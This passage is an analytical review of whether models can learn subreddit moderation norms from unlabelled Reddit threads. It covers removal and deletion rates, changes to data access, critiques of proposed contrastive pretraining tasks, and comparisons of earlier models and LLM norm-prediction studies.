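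Across all 97 subreddits, 6.25% of surviving comments broke a macro norm (margin of error 5.36% to 7.13%). In a smaller repeat covering the last three weeks of December 2020 (the abstract says 2020–2021), 4.28% did (2.50% to 6.26%). The researchers also had annotators read samples of removed comments, and estimated that moderators had removed 4.86% of all macro-norm violations in the earlier period and 10.54% in the later one.

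The paper's introduction gives slightly higher figures for surviving violations, 6.39% and 4.44%, without explaining the difference. The abstract describes 6.25% as a share of "all comments", but the results section specifies a share of the comments moderators left up. This inconsistency can't explain the introduction's figures, because counting the removed violations as well would give about 6.5% and 4.8%. Perhaps the introduction reports an earlier run of the random resampling. The differences are much smaller than the margins of error, so they are unimportant.

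Moderators removed some kinds of violation far more often than others. In 2016–17 they took down 35% of comments with links to pornography, 26% of those that abused or criticised moderators, and 13% of those that accused someone of being too sensitive. They removed only about 4% of misogynistic or vulgar comments and about 4% of politically inflammatory ones. By December 2020 the removal rate for links to pornography had reached 45%, and the rates for nearly all the other kinds had risen too. Personal attacks made up about half of the violations that stayed up in 2016–17 and 62% in 2020.

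These comments may not all have broken the norms of the subreddits where people posted them. The annotators read each comment without its thread and applied the same eight norms everywhere. They found violations in 14% of surviving comments in r/politics and 0.9% in r/AskHistorians, but r/politics may accept some of what they counted as inflammatory. Leaving out the political and adult subreddits lowers the 2016–17 estimate only to 5.26%, so tolerance in those subreddits doesn't explain most of it.

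If moderators leave up 95% of violations, they may not mind most of them, though some evidence suggests that they miss many. Among subreddits on similar topics, those with more moderators per comment had fewer surviving violations. Links to pornography, which a bot can recognise from the web address, had the highest removal rate. But moderators probably also see many mild insults and leave them up. The study can't distinguish the insults they missed from the ones they tolerated, and a model given the same threads couldn't either.

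The estimates also suggest that most removed comments didn't break macro norms. Park, Seering and Bernstein estimate that over 16 million macro-norm violations were left up in 2016–17. If those were 95% of the total, moderators removed a little over 800,000 such violations, out of some 2.8 million removed comments. Many of the other two million presumably broke local norms, such as those against jokes or comments that only say thanks. The study didn't measure how thoroughly moderators enforce local norms, and a bot could enforce some of them almost completely.

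### Common attacks and missing thanks

Two invented subreddits illustrate how weak and strong enforcement change a corpus. In the one with weak enforcement, members write 10,000 comments, of which 625 (6.25%) are personal attacks. Moderators remove 31 of the attacks, about one in twenty, and nothing else. The visible threads then contain 594 attacks among 9,969 comments, or 6.0%.

About one in every 17 comments in these threads is an attack, so a model trained to predict the comments may well be trained on more attacks than jokes or apologies. The model can't learn from the frequency of attacks that moderators object to them, although it might learn this from replies that tell the attackers off.

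In the other subreddit, moderators have set a bot to remove comments that only say thank you. Members write 10,000 comments, including 400 bare thank-yous and 20 comments in verse, which are rare but acceptable. The bot removes 380 of the thank-yous and misses the other 20 because of their unusual wording. Thank-yous and poems therefore each make up about 0.2% of the 9,620 visible comments, even though the bot removed 95% of the thank-yous and none of the poems.

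The general relationship is:

visible share = share of comments posted × (1 − removal rate for that type) / (1 − overall removal rate)

The visible share is 0.04 × 0.05 / 0.962 for the thank-yous and 0.002 × 1 / 0.962 for the poems, or about 0.2% in both cases. Somebody who knows only the visible share and the overall removal rate can't work out how many comments of that type members posted or what proportion moderators removed. Collecting more threads would make the 0.2% estimate more precise, but it would still fit both a forbidden type of comment and a rare one.

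A model trained on many other subreddits has more evidence, because people thank each other after helpful answers in almost all of them. The lack of thanks here might therefore stand out, while the lack of verse would not. This comparison is probably the best way to learn such a norm from visible threads alone, but thanks would also be missing if members just upvoted when they were grateful. It also works only for local norms. If moderators remove something equally thoroughly across the whole site, there is no ordinary subreddit to compare with.

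### Copying threads early or late

To count the thank-yous members wrote, builders could copy the comments before moderators act. For years, most researchers got early copies from Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) counted more than 100 peer-reviewed publications using it by late 2019. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) drew on 6.2 billion comments and 733 million posts from the archive. Pushshift collected posts and comments soon after they appeared, so it may lack later edits. It also lacks anything that disappeared before it began collecting, so its oldest threads could be missing some violations.

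A corpus made only of early copies includes the thank-yous and attacks that are missing from visible threads, as long as the archive copied them before they were removed. But it doesn't show that moderators objected to them. In the hypothetical subreddit with the bot, bare thanks would make up 4% of the comments and look ordinary.

To recover the removals, builders need an early copy of the threads and a late one. Chandrasekharan and colleagues left 24 hours between copies, which is long enough to catch most removals. *Adjusting for Confounders with Text* (2020) identified r/science users who had had a post removed by comparing a copy made within seconds of posting with another made about two months later. A longer gap catches slower moderation decisions, but it also gives users more time to delete their own posts.

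The table shows what each kind of corpus would contain for the subreddit with the bot.

| Corpus | Bare thanks | Comments in verse | Evidence of removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early copies | 400 | 20 | None |
| Late copies without markers | 20 | 20 | None |
| Late copies with markers | 20 | 20 | 380 "[removed]" stubs with no text |
| Early and late copies compared | 400 | 20 | Whether each comment was still up |

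Comparing the copies solves the problem of the thank-yous and the poems, since it shows that 380 of 400 thank-yous disappeared and none of the poems did. But it also labels every comment with a moderation outcome, so the conversation is no longer unlabelled, even though nobody annotated it by hand. Chandrasekharan and colleagues used the same kind of data to train their classifiers.

Including removals in the pretraining corpus may be fine for builders who only want a useful moderation tool, but it matters a great deal for anyone testing whether models can learn norms from unlabelled threads. If a model trained on removals predicts them well, that is weak evidence of what it learned from conversation. Even two copies of the threads don't help with passive norms, where nobody has posted anything for moderators to remove.

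Corpus builders also choose which threads to copy. For their preliminary experiment, Hebert and colleagues took the 8,000 highest-scoring discussions from each group of subreddits they studied. High-scoring discussions are a sensible place to learn what members like, but they also attract the most readers, and probably the most reports and moderator attention, so what remains visible in them may be unusually clean. Quiet threads that moderators never opened might contain more of the behaviour that the norms address.

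### Removal markers and lost replies

Builders who work from late copies have to decide whether to keep the "[removed]" stubs, which are enough for some purposes, such as counting removals. Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-up Systems at Scale*, used them to count removals across 107,006 subreddits and found that removals grow somewhat faster than the number of active members. The exponent is about 1.15, so a subreddit with ten times as many active members would have about 14 times as many removals. The number of comments grows at nearly the same rate, so moderators in large and small subreddits remove roughly similar shares of them.

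A model could learn from the stubs where in a conversation removals tend to happen, for example in replies to questions about vaccines. It would not learn whether moderators had removed jokes, insults or medical advice. The stubs are also weak labels. If the training task is to guess a hidden comment, the right answer will sometimes be "[removed]", so the model will get better at predicting when moderators remove comments.

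Dropping the stubs avoids this but can garble the thread. Suppose someone asks a simple question, a second person calls them an idiot, and a third replies, "There's no need for that." Moderators remove the insult. If the builders delete the stub and attach the third comment to the question, it looks like a reprimand for asking a simple question. If they delete everything below the stub, they lose a clear statement of the norm. A neutral placeholder that marks only that a comment is missing preserves the structure without revealing whether a moderator or the author removed the comment.

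When moderators remove an insult, they often also remove the replies that reprimand it. Of the removed comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected, 23% were replies to other removed comments, which the researchers discarded from their data.

Discarding replies to removed comments also excludes some real violations. Some people answer an insult with a worse one, and the method drops the second insult because it replies to a removed comment. The remaining data will underrepresent long quarrels. Keeping every removed reply as an example of a violation would be worse, since a model could learn that asking people to be civil breaks a norm. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text of these replies as context without treating their removal as evidence that they broke a norm.

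### Posts that authors delete

Authors also delete much of what they post on Reddit. The blog post *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* gives figures for posts that start threads, but not for comments. In three popular advice subreddits, authors had deleted 48% of the posts in a sample that began in March 2022. The figure was 32% in subreddits on sensitive subjects such as addiction and depression, and about 20% in technology subreddits.

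In r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong, posters had deleted 43% of posts and moderators had removed 78%. These add up to 121%, so at least 21% of posts must have been both deleted and removed. A single marker can't record both events, so anyone who relies on it to build a corpus will misclassify some of these posts.

When the opening post disappears, the replies below it often survive. The training data then includes hundreds of replies telling someone off but no record of what that person did, and an advice forum may have thousands of such threads. Deletions by the poster don't mean the same thing as removals by a moderator, but they aren't random either. Someone who deletes a post after a wave of criticism may have accepted that it broke a norm, and a copy of the thread collected afterwards will lack the violation, just as if a moderator had removed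 it.

Early copies would preserve these posts against their authors' wishes. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reports that a policy Reddit published in May 2024 bars companies that license its data from using deleted posts or comments. The wording quoted in Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* covers what users delete and what Reddit removes for breaking its site-wide Content Policy. The quoted passage doesn't mention comments that volunteer moderators remove under their own subreddit's rules, which someone building a corpus would most want. Pixel Envy also doubts that anyone can remove a deleted post from a model that has already trained on it.

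### A dataset that lost most of its discussions

Labelled datasets also lose data to removals and deletions if researchers have to download the text from Reddit again. The 2021 Contextual Abuse Dataset had 1,394 discussions with 27,487 labels. When Hebert and colleagues checked it through Reddit's official data service in November 2025, they found 183 discussions with 2,765 labels, a loss of 87% of the discussions and 90% of the labels in about four years.

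Hebert and colleagues attribute the losses to a "cat-and-mouse game" in which platforms have good reason to remove exactly the content that researchers need. This is plausible for a dataset about abuse, but they don't break the losses down by cause. Users may have deleted many of the posts themselves, and some subreddits may have closed. The surviving discussions average 15 labels each, compared with 20 in the original dataset, so long discussions may have been more likely to disappear, or the remaining ones may have lost some of their comments.

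The surviving discussions are unlikely to be a fair sample of the original set. If the worst abuse was the most likely to be removed, a model could score well on what is left by handling mild cases, and comparing its score with one from 2021 would mean comparing results on different tests. Hebert and colleagues cite the shrinkage as a reason to pretrain on unlabelled threads, which are still plentiful. That is a fair argument about quantity, but the same removals have also taken material out of the unlabelled threads.

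Some researchers now design studies that don't need the removed text. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset about the effects of moderation, leaves out removed posts because they are not accessible. To study post removals, it uses comments from the three months before and after a peak in removals in June 2022. These comments can show how members reacted to stricter moderation, but not what moderators had objected to.

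### Access to Reddit data

Making two copies requires fast, repeated access to Reddit. Researchers have mostly used the main public route, Reddit's Data API, which lets programs request posts and comments, but Reddit is closing it. When Reddit announced restrictions in April 2023, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said researchers would keep free access (Fortune, 2023). Reddit also cut off Pushshift, partly because it was slow to handle deletion requests. People now need approval as Reddit moderators to use Pushshift's search tool.

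On September 30, 2026, Reddit set out a timetable for ending public access to its Data API. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company planned to stop accepting new requests on October 31, start cutting off unregistered users on January 12, 2027, and end the remaining public access in March 2027. After that, developers will have to work inside Reddit's own app platform or hold a written agreement with the company. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) quotes Huffman's reasons for a related change, which include stopping bots from copying the site's data. Reddit is also ending the ability to read the site without an account. In Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026), the Cornell researcher Sarah Gilbert warned that people who only read Reddit would soon lose access to its communities.

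Academics may still be able to get access through Reddit for Researchers, a programme that Reddit is building with the non-profit OpenMined. It aims to let them analyse Reddit data while protecting users' privacy. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reports dozens of participants. The programme could suit a study that counts things, but training a large model on whole threads is much more demanding, and a privacy rule that hides deleted and removed text would make it impossible to compare copies.

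Commercial data is a poor substitute, at least in the one case where the details are public. Brandwatch (2026), which sells tools for tracking what people say online, told customers that from August 2026 it would receive 55% of Reddit content within an hour and 89% within three hours, though some items could take about 30 hours. Anything a bot removes immediately would probably never appear. Brandwatch also lost the vote scores, so its customers can't use them to judge what members approve of. Its main research product keeps only 13 months of history.

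Universities have saved some of the older material. AusReddit, an archive at Queensland University of Technology, holds more than 131 million comments from 593 Australian subreddits, as Fleet writes in *Exploring AusReddit*. Researchers elsewhere can search its aggregate data up to January 2025, which helps them track topics but doesn't give them threads for training.

Builders without an agreement may therefore have to rely on years-old copies, and enforcement can change quickly. Moderators of r/AmItheAsshole removed 14% of posts in the 2018 sample and 78% in the 2022 sample. A model trained on the 2018 threads would have learned the forum's norms from many posts that moderators might have removed in 2022.

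## Choosing the pretraining task

During pretraining, a model learns mainly what helps it with the task it is given. If the task is to guess the next word, norms matter only when they affect which word comes next. Ideally, a moderation model would be pretrained on a task that no model could do well without knowing a community's norms. Hebert and colleagues propose four tasks with this aim, but a model could do much of each one without learning those norms.

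### A transformer for discussion trees

The proposal builds on mDT, a model that decides whether a comment is hate speech by looking at the whole Reddit discussion around it, including images (Hebert, Sahu and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-Modal Discussion Transformer*). A transformer is a model that repeatedly updates the embedding of each item using information from the other items, and learns which of them to rely on. The items are pieces of words in a chatbot, but in a graph transformer they can be whole comments, and the model also receives information about which comment replies to which.

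A comment's meaning often depends on the surrounding discussion. "You people never learn" is a joke under a photo of a burnt cake but may be hateful under a post about refugees. A model like mDT needs labelled comments with their full discussions, but many labelled datasets contain only isolated comments. That shortage is one reason Hebert and colleagues want to pretrain mDT on unlabelled threads.

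### What each task could teach

In the reply task, some of the links between comments are hidden, and the model predicts whether one comment replies to another. Hebert and colleagues argue that this teaches a graph transformer more than it would teach older graph networks, which pass information along the links and so have the structure built in. But a model could often find the answer by matching related words. For example, a comment that mentions yeast probably belongs with one that asks about sourdough.

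A model can't link a reply such as "That's not how we talk to people here" to an insult by matching words. It has to learn which comments attract reprimands, and that is evidence of an injunctive norm. But reprimands are probably a small share of replies, so a model could do well on the task while handling them badly. The task also has many reasonable wrong answers. "I agree" could be a reply to almost any opinion, and Hebert and colleagues suggest that the scoring should allow for this.

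The reconstruction task hides an entire comment, and the model must predict its embedding from the rest of the discussion. This requires learning what kind of comment people usually post at that point, such as a long answer in r/AskHistorians or a joke in r/funny, which is mostly a descriptive norm. The model also learns only from comments that survived, so it can't easily tell forbidden comments from rare ones. Surviving replies below the hidden comment provide a little more evidence. If they include "Reported" and "What is wrong with you?", the hidden comment was probably offensive.

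Hebert and colleagues expect this task to be very hard. Researchers have used a similar one in chemistry, where the model fills in a missing atom, but there are far fewer kinds of atom than possible comments. The model may also learn to predict an average of the likely comments. Suppose that jokes have the embedding (1, 0), serious answers have (0, 1), and half of the hidden comments are jokes. If the loss is the squared distance from the right answer, a model that can't tell which kind is hidden does best by guessing (0.5, 0.5), which describes neither a joke nor a serious answer.

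For the branch task, builders take two separate branches of replies from the same thread and remove the opening post. The model learns to match these branches with each other and not with branches from other threads. The two branches usually share a subject, so the model can often match them by subject alone. They may also share expectations specific to the thread, for instance if the opening post asked for serious answers only. However, the task could work against learning a community's norms. It treats branches from two different r/askscience threads as unrelated, so training can push their embeddings apart even though the same moderators enforce the same norms in both.

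The community task treats two threads from the same community as a pair, and threads from different communities as unrelated. Hebert and colleagues hope the model will learn each community's "social fingerprint", including its dialect, interests and unwritten rules. The task needs no annotation, because every Reddit thread already comes with the name of its subreddit. Of the four tasks, this one targets local norms most directly, and it is the only one Hebert and colleagues have tried.

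Versions of the other three tasks already existed in *MPC-BERT* (2021), which trained a model to identify which comment another comment replies to, restore a hidden comment, and detect when two parts of a conversation share a starting point. The goal was to work out who was speaking to whom and to choose suitable responses, and the model did both much better than earlier models. *MPC-BERT* did not test whether the model had learned any norms.

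### The InfoNCE loss

The branch and community tasks are both contrastive tasks, which pull the embeddings of paired items together and push those of unpaired items apart. For both, Hebert and colleagues suggest a loss called InfoNCE. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced InfoNCE for tasks such as picking out the true continuation of a sound recording from a set of candidates. For the community task, it looks like this:

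L = −E[ ln( f(*x*⁺, *c*) / Σⱼ f(*x*ⱼ, *c*) ) ]

- *L* is the loss.
- *c* is the embedding of the anchor, the thread that the model compares with the others.
- *x*ⱼ is the embedding of one of the *N* candidate threads, with *j* running from 1 to *N*.
- *x*⁺ is the embedding of the only candidate from the same community as the anchor.
- f is a positive score for how well a candidate matches the anchor. A common choice is e^*s*, where *s* is the similarity of the two embeddings.
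- Σⱼ adds up the scores of all *N* candidates, including the right one.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- E is the average over many anchors and sets of candidates.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the right candidate. Suppose the anchor comes from r/science and the model compares it with four threads.

| Candidate | Similarity *s* | Score e^*s* | Probability |
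| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another r/science thread | 2 | 7.39 | 64% |
| r/history thread | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| r/politics thread | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |
| r/nba thread | −1 | 0.37 | 3% |

The loss for this anchor is −ln 0.64, or about 0.44. A model that gave all four candidates the same score would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. If training raises the similarity of the two r/science threads from 2 to 4, the correct candidate's probability rises to 93% and the loss falls to 0.07.

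Further learning also lowers the loss less as the model improves. A small increase in the right candidate's similarity lowers the loss by about (1 − *p*) times that increase, where *p* is the candidate's current probability. In the example, this factor drops from 0.36 to 0.07. So if the model learns an easy way to identify the right thread, learning a harder way too will barely lower the loss.

### The experiment and its plot

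Hebert and colleagues tried the community task on mDT. They averaged the embeddings of all the comments in a discussion into a single embedding, then trained the model with InfoNCE.

Hebert and colleagues used groups of subreddits from earlier work by Waller and Anderson (2021), rather than treating each subreddit as its own community. Waller and Anderson had placed subreddits close together if they had many members in common. The experiment covered left-leaning and right-leaning politics, younger and older users, and male and female users. For each group, Hebert and colleagues took the 8,000 discussions with the most upvotes, for a total of 48,000 if each of the six labels counts as a group.

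Hebert and colleagues plotted each discussion as a dot in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that reduces long embeddings to two coordinates while trying to keep similar items close together. They report that the discussions separated clearly by age and politics, but they don't report the same for gender.

In this experiment, Hebert and colleagues didn't predict moderation decisions, measure numerically how well the groups separated, or compare the results with mDT before the extra training. They had trained the model to place discussions from the same group together, so a plot showing them together mainly shows that the training worked. They describe the result as preliminary and include it to motivate further research, which is a fair use of it.

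Ranking discussions by upvotes favours well-received threads, which may contain few violations to learn from. It probably favours large subreddits too, since a thread needs many readers to get tens of thousands of upvotes. The "left-leaning" dots could come mostly from a few big forums, and the model might have learned only to recognise those forums.

### Topic, dialect or norms

A model could tell r/science from r/politics by topic, using words like "enzyme" and "senator", without learning either community's norms. This weakens Hebert and colleagues' argument, which depends on a model having to learn norms to tell communities apart.

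Chandrasekharan and colleagues foresaw this problem and avoided it by comparing subreddits' removal classifiers instead of the wording of their comments. That isn't possible with the community task, which includes no information about removals.

InfoNCE especially favours learning topic. van den Oord and colleagues show that the best possible score for a candidate is proportional to how much more likely the candidate is given the anchor than it is overall. The similarity is the logarithm of this score. Suppose that threads mentioning enzymes are 50 times as common in r/science as in the whole collection, while threads without jokes are only twice as common. If the two features are independent, the enzymes add ln 50, or 3.9, to the similarity and the lack of jokes adds ln 2, or 0.7. The model would learn mostly to detect enzymes, and learning to detect jokes as well would then improve its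 predictions very little.

Something similar happened in van den Oord and colleagues' experiments with speech. They trained a model to pick out the true continuation of a recording, then tested how well its embeddings identified 41 kinds of speech sound. Accuracy was 57.3% when the wrong candidates came from other recordings by various speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker as the true continuation. This is likely because, with various speakers, the model could find the right answer by recognising the voice and had less need to learn the sounds. In the community task, a model could similarly find the right answer by recognising the topic and have less need to learn the norms.

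Using only six groups also limits what the model can learn. The two threads in a pair are matched only by group, so once the model can identify each thread's group, learning anything else, including how that group's moderators treat jokes, can't lower the loss. With thousands of separate subreddits, the model would have to make much finer distinctions, and norms would be more likely to help it make them.

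Still, communities differ in more than topic. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) looked at eight subreddits that were either supportive of or hostile to particular social groups, and found that their nearest neighbours tended to share the same attitude. Topic alone seems unlikely to explain this, because a supportive forum and a hostile one can discuss the same people. A community's attitudes sometimes coincide with its norms. One of Chandrasekharan and colleagues' macro norms is against opposing a subreddit's view of Donald Trump, so a model that learned to separate left-leaning from right-leaning threads would have learned something relevant to that norm, though it might have learned nothing about norms on thank-yous.

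### A fairer test

A better experiment would use communities that discuss the same things but moderate differently. One candidate pair is r/Games and r/gaming. Both are about video games, but Chandrasekharan and colleagues put r/Games in the same moderation group as r/AskHistorians and r/science, where moderators seem to remove jokes and small talk, and r/gaming in the large group with r/funny. Other candidates are r/PoliticalDiscussion and r/politics, and r/fantasyfootball and r/nfl, which are also split between groups. The groups depend on imperfect classifiers, so someone should first check that the moderators do act differently.

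Even two gaming forums may prefer different games, so the threads need matching too. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) used matched conversations to test whether a model could predict that a conversation would turn hostile. Each hostile Wikipedia conversation was paired with a civil one from the same talk page, and each hostile Reddit conversation with a civil one under the same post. For r/Games and r/gaming, researchers could match threads about the same trailer and use them as the wrong candidates during pretraining, which would make topic much less useful as a shortcut.

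A topic-only baseline, most simply a model given only the titles of the opening posts, would show how much of the result comes from topic. If it separates Hebert and colleagues' groups as well as mDT does, their plot is not evidence that mDT learned how people behave in the comments. This check would take little compute, since they trained mDT on a single graphics card.

Beating that baseline would not show that the model had learned the norms moderators enforce, because it might recognise r/Games from its abbreviations, in-jokes or punctuation. Some of these habits are descriptive norms, but moderators don't remove comments for lacking in-jokes. The embeddings therefore also have to help predict moderation decisions, ideally on similar comments that one forum removed and the other kept.

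Hebert and colleagues want to reduce the need for labels, so researchers should measure how many labels pretraining saves. They could fine-tune each model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled comments and plot its AUROC at each size. The models should include an ordinary language model and one given extra pretraining on the same threads with the community names shuffled, so that it trains on the same text without learning which threads come from the same community.

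Suppose the ordinary model needs 2,000 labelled comments to reach an AUROC of 0.80, the one with shuffled names needs 1,200, and the one with the real community task needs 500. Reading more Reddit has then reduced the number of labels needed by 800, and the community task has reduced it by another 700. If the last two models need about the same number, the community task has added nothing. It could even make the model worse. Hebert and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining graph models sometimes makes them worse at their final task, and they attribute this to pretraining tasks that don't suit the final one.

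The results should also be broken down by norm, because an average can hide improvements on unusual cases. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* reports that adding community information to BERT, Google's 2018 language model, raised its accuracy at recognising derogatory uses of slurs only from 88.6% to 89.3%. But the share of reclaimed slurs (used by members of the targeted group) that the model wrongly labelled derogatory fell from 47% to 40%. This improvement is relevant here because communities differ on whether a slur is acceptable from a particular speaker.

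### Earlier models pretrained on online conversation

No experiment so far meets all these conditions, but some earlier models offer real support for pretraining on unlabelled conversation.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built a model called CRAFT to warn moderators before a conversation turned into personal attacks. They first trained it to write the next comment in unlabelled conversations. One part summarised each comment, another combined the summaries in order, and a third produced a reply. They then fine-tuned the model on a few thousand labelled conversations. Without pretraining, the model did no better than guessing.

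Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) built HateBERT by training BERT further to guess hidden words in about 1.5 million messages from subreddits that Reddit had banned for abusive or hateful content. They then fine-tuned it on labelled tweets.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2023) came closest to directly testing Hebert and colleagues' idea, in *One-Model-Connects-All*. They built a network connecting 5,126 subreddits with about 988,000 users and 1.9 million posts and comments from 2017, then hid some of the texts and connections and trained a model to recover them. They tested the model on NormVio, the dataset of removals for which moderators had cited a rule.

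The table compares each model with and without its pretraining on online conversation. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Model | Test | Measure | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRAFT | Forecasting personal attacks on Wikipedia | Accuracy | About 50% | 66.5% |
| CRAFT | Forecasting removals for rudeness in r/changemyview | Accuracy | About 50% | 63.4% |
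| HateBERT | Abusive tweets | Macro F1 | 72.7% | 76.5% |
| HateBERT | Hate speech against women and migrants | Macro F1 | 48.0% | 51.6% |
| HateBERT | Offensive tweets | Macro F1 | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Ma and colleagues' model | Rule violations in NormVio | Macro F1 | 74.4% | 75.5% |

CRAFT gained far more than the others, probably because it did not build on an existing language model. HateBERT started from BERT, and Ma and colleagues' model started from embeddings made by another general language model, so both already modelled English well. Most of CRAFT's gain may have come from learning basic English, which it could also have learned from books.

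Later results support this reading. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on a larger set of r/changemyview conversations. CRAFT reached an accuracy of 62.8%. The general language models had no special pretraining on conversations, yet the smaller version of BERT reached 65.3% and Google's Gemma2 9B reached 71.0%. Versions of the best models that could not use the earlier comments in a conversation lost no more than 2.5 points of accuracy. This makes large gains from thread structure seem less likely, although rudeness may be easier to spot in a single comment than many local violations are.

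Ma and colleagues' gain of 1.1 points is small, but the comparison is unusually fair because they gave the rival language models extra pretraining on the same Reddit data and averaged the results over five runs. Pretraining also helped their model improve faster in the early rounds of fine-tuning, so it might reduce the number of labels needed, but they didn't test it with fewer labels. Their pretraining data had no removed texts and didn't record which comment replied to which, so we can learn little from the result about the reply and branch tasks.

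Some of the model's success may come from information about who wrote a comment. Without user information, its macro F1 fell to 73.1%, a bigger drop than skipping pretraining caused. Ma and colleagues found that among the 4,541 users with at least two comments in NormVio, 3,300 had either only violations or only acceptable comments. A model that learns which users tend to have comments removed will predict removals better, even if it learns nothing more about norms. It could also treat the same joke differently depending on who made it.

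HateBERT shows most clearly that a model can get better at detecting abuse without learning what people disapprove of. Caselli and colleagues had BERT and HateBERT complete the sentence "Women are ...". BERT's top suggestions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were three insults about intelligence. HateBERT had learned the descriptive norm of forums where such insults were ordinary. It then learned from labelled tweets which language to flag, and having already seen so much abuse presumably made that easier. A model pretrained on r/politics could likewise get better at detecting insults because it had seen many of them, without learning whether anyone there objected.

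### What general language models know about norms

Large language models are another reason for optimism, since they seem to have learned many everyday norms from text. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the study asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating for every scenario.

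GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants were further from the average ratings than GPT-4.5 was. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each closer than at least 98% of participants. The ratings measure approval, so the models had learned about injunctive norms as well as common behaviour.

The comparison favoured the models, because the researchers asked them to predict the average but asked the participants for their own views. Someone who thinks it's fine to chew gum in church counts as inaccurate even if they know most people disagree. Companies also train chatbots on human feedback after pretraining, so the models' knowledge may not all come from unlabelled text. Even so, the result is impressive and makes it quite plausible that a model could learn Reddit's macro norms without labelled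 violations.

The models made some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7 for reading in church, while people gave it 6.4, and two of the other three models also rated it much too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people had hymns and prayers in mind, while the models' ratings reflected reading a book during the service. All four models also underestimated how acceptable it is to mumble at the cinema, where mumbling is more considerate than talking normally. In both cases, the models seem to have rated the behaviour in general, without accounting for how the setting changes it.

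Moderators of a subreddit need a model that captures how that community's norms differ from everyone else's, and general models look much weaker at this. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked four language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to predict each society's average ratings. The predicted differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect.

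The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, models learn local norms mainly from text that discusses them. People have written a lot about whether kissing in public is acceptable in different countries, but probably very little about whether a comment that says only "thank you" is acceptable on r/AskReddit.

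This weakness is also the best argument for the community task. The task trains a model to detect how communities differ, which general models seem to do poorly, using thousands of real threads from each community. If builders can stop the model from relying on topic, it might learn local differences that nobody has written about.

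## Reading approval and objection in threads

Members of a forum react to each other's comments by telling people off, apologising, agreeing, and voting comments up or down, even where nobody has written about the forum's norms. In unlabelled threads, these reactions are the most direct evidence of injunctive norms, meaning what members approve or disapprove of. Replies often include reasons, but few members write replies, and many more vote without saying why.

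### How newcomers learn a forum's norms

A newcomer has to work out a forum's norms from much the same threads that a model would train on. In a 2012 chapter on regulating behaviour in online communities, Kiesler, Kraut, Resnick and Kittur say that newcomers learn norms by watching other people's behaviour and its consequences, getting feedback on their own posts, and reading codes of conduct. Much of this information never appears as text in a thread.

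| Way of learning | What the visible thread contains | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching others | Surviving comments and replies to them | Removed comments, and often the objections below them |
| Getting feedback | Critical replies, vote scores | Reports, private messages from moderators |
| Reading codes of conduct | Replies that quote a rule | The rules page, reminders in the comment box |

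Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, measured how much newcomers adapt before they first comment in a community. They chose 65 political subreddits where the share of toxic comments, as identified by Perspective, was steady for at least three months and unusually high or low. They then compared each newcomer's first comment with that person's comments in other political subreddits the month before.

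In r/NeutralPolitics, 4.2% of comments were toxic, compared with 22.2% across political subreddits. People who joined were already 2.9 percentage points less toxic elsewhere than people who didn't. Their first comments in r/NeutralPolitics were less toxic by another 13.2 points, and their behaviour there hardly changed after that. Across the 65 subreddits, newcomers had on average closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap in toxicity between political subreddits overall and the one they joined by their first comment. About two-thirds of that came from changing how they wrote. In other subreddits, they were as toxic in the month after joining as in the month before.

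Some of these first comments may have been second attempts, because the researchers could not recover most of the comments that bots removed within seconds. But removals of toxic comments can't explain why newcomers also adapted to unusually toxic forums. In r/uncensorednews, their first comments were 10.4 points more toxic than their comments elsewhere.

This is encouraging for community-norm pretraining, since people seem to learn how toxic a forum is without anyone correcting them. But these people may have read the rules as well as the threads, and Rajadesingan and colleagues could not separate the two. Toxicity is also easy to notice, and the researchers expect harder norms, such as those of r/NoSleep, to take longer to learn.

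r/NoSleep is a forum for horror stories where commenters must treat every story as true. Asking whether a story really happened breaks the rules, and so does complimenting the author on it. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed 12 people about how the forum coped after May 2014, when Reddit began subscribing every new user to it automatically. It had about 240,000 subscribers at the time and twice as many within a month. One moderator felt like "a real jerk" for telling friendly readers that they couldn't praise good writing.

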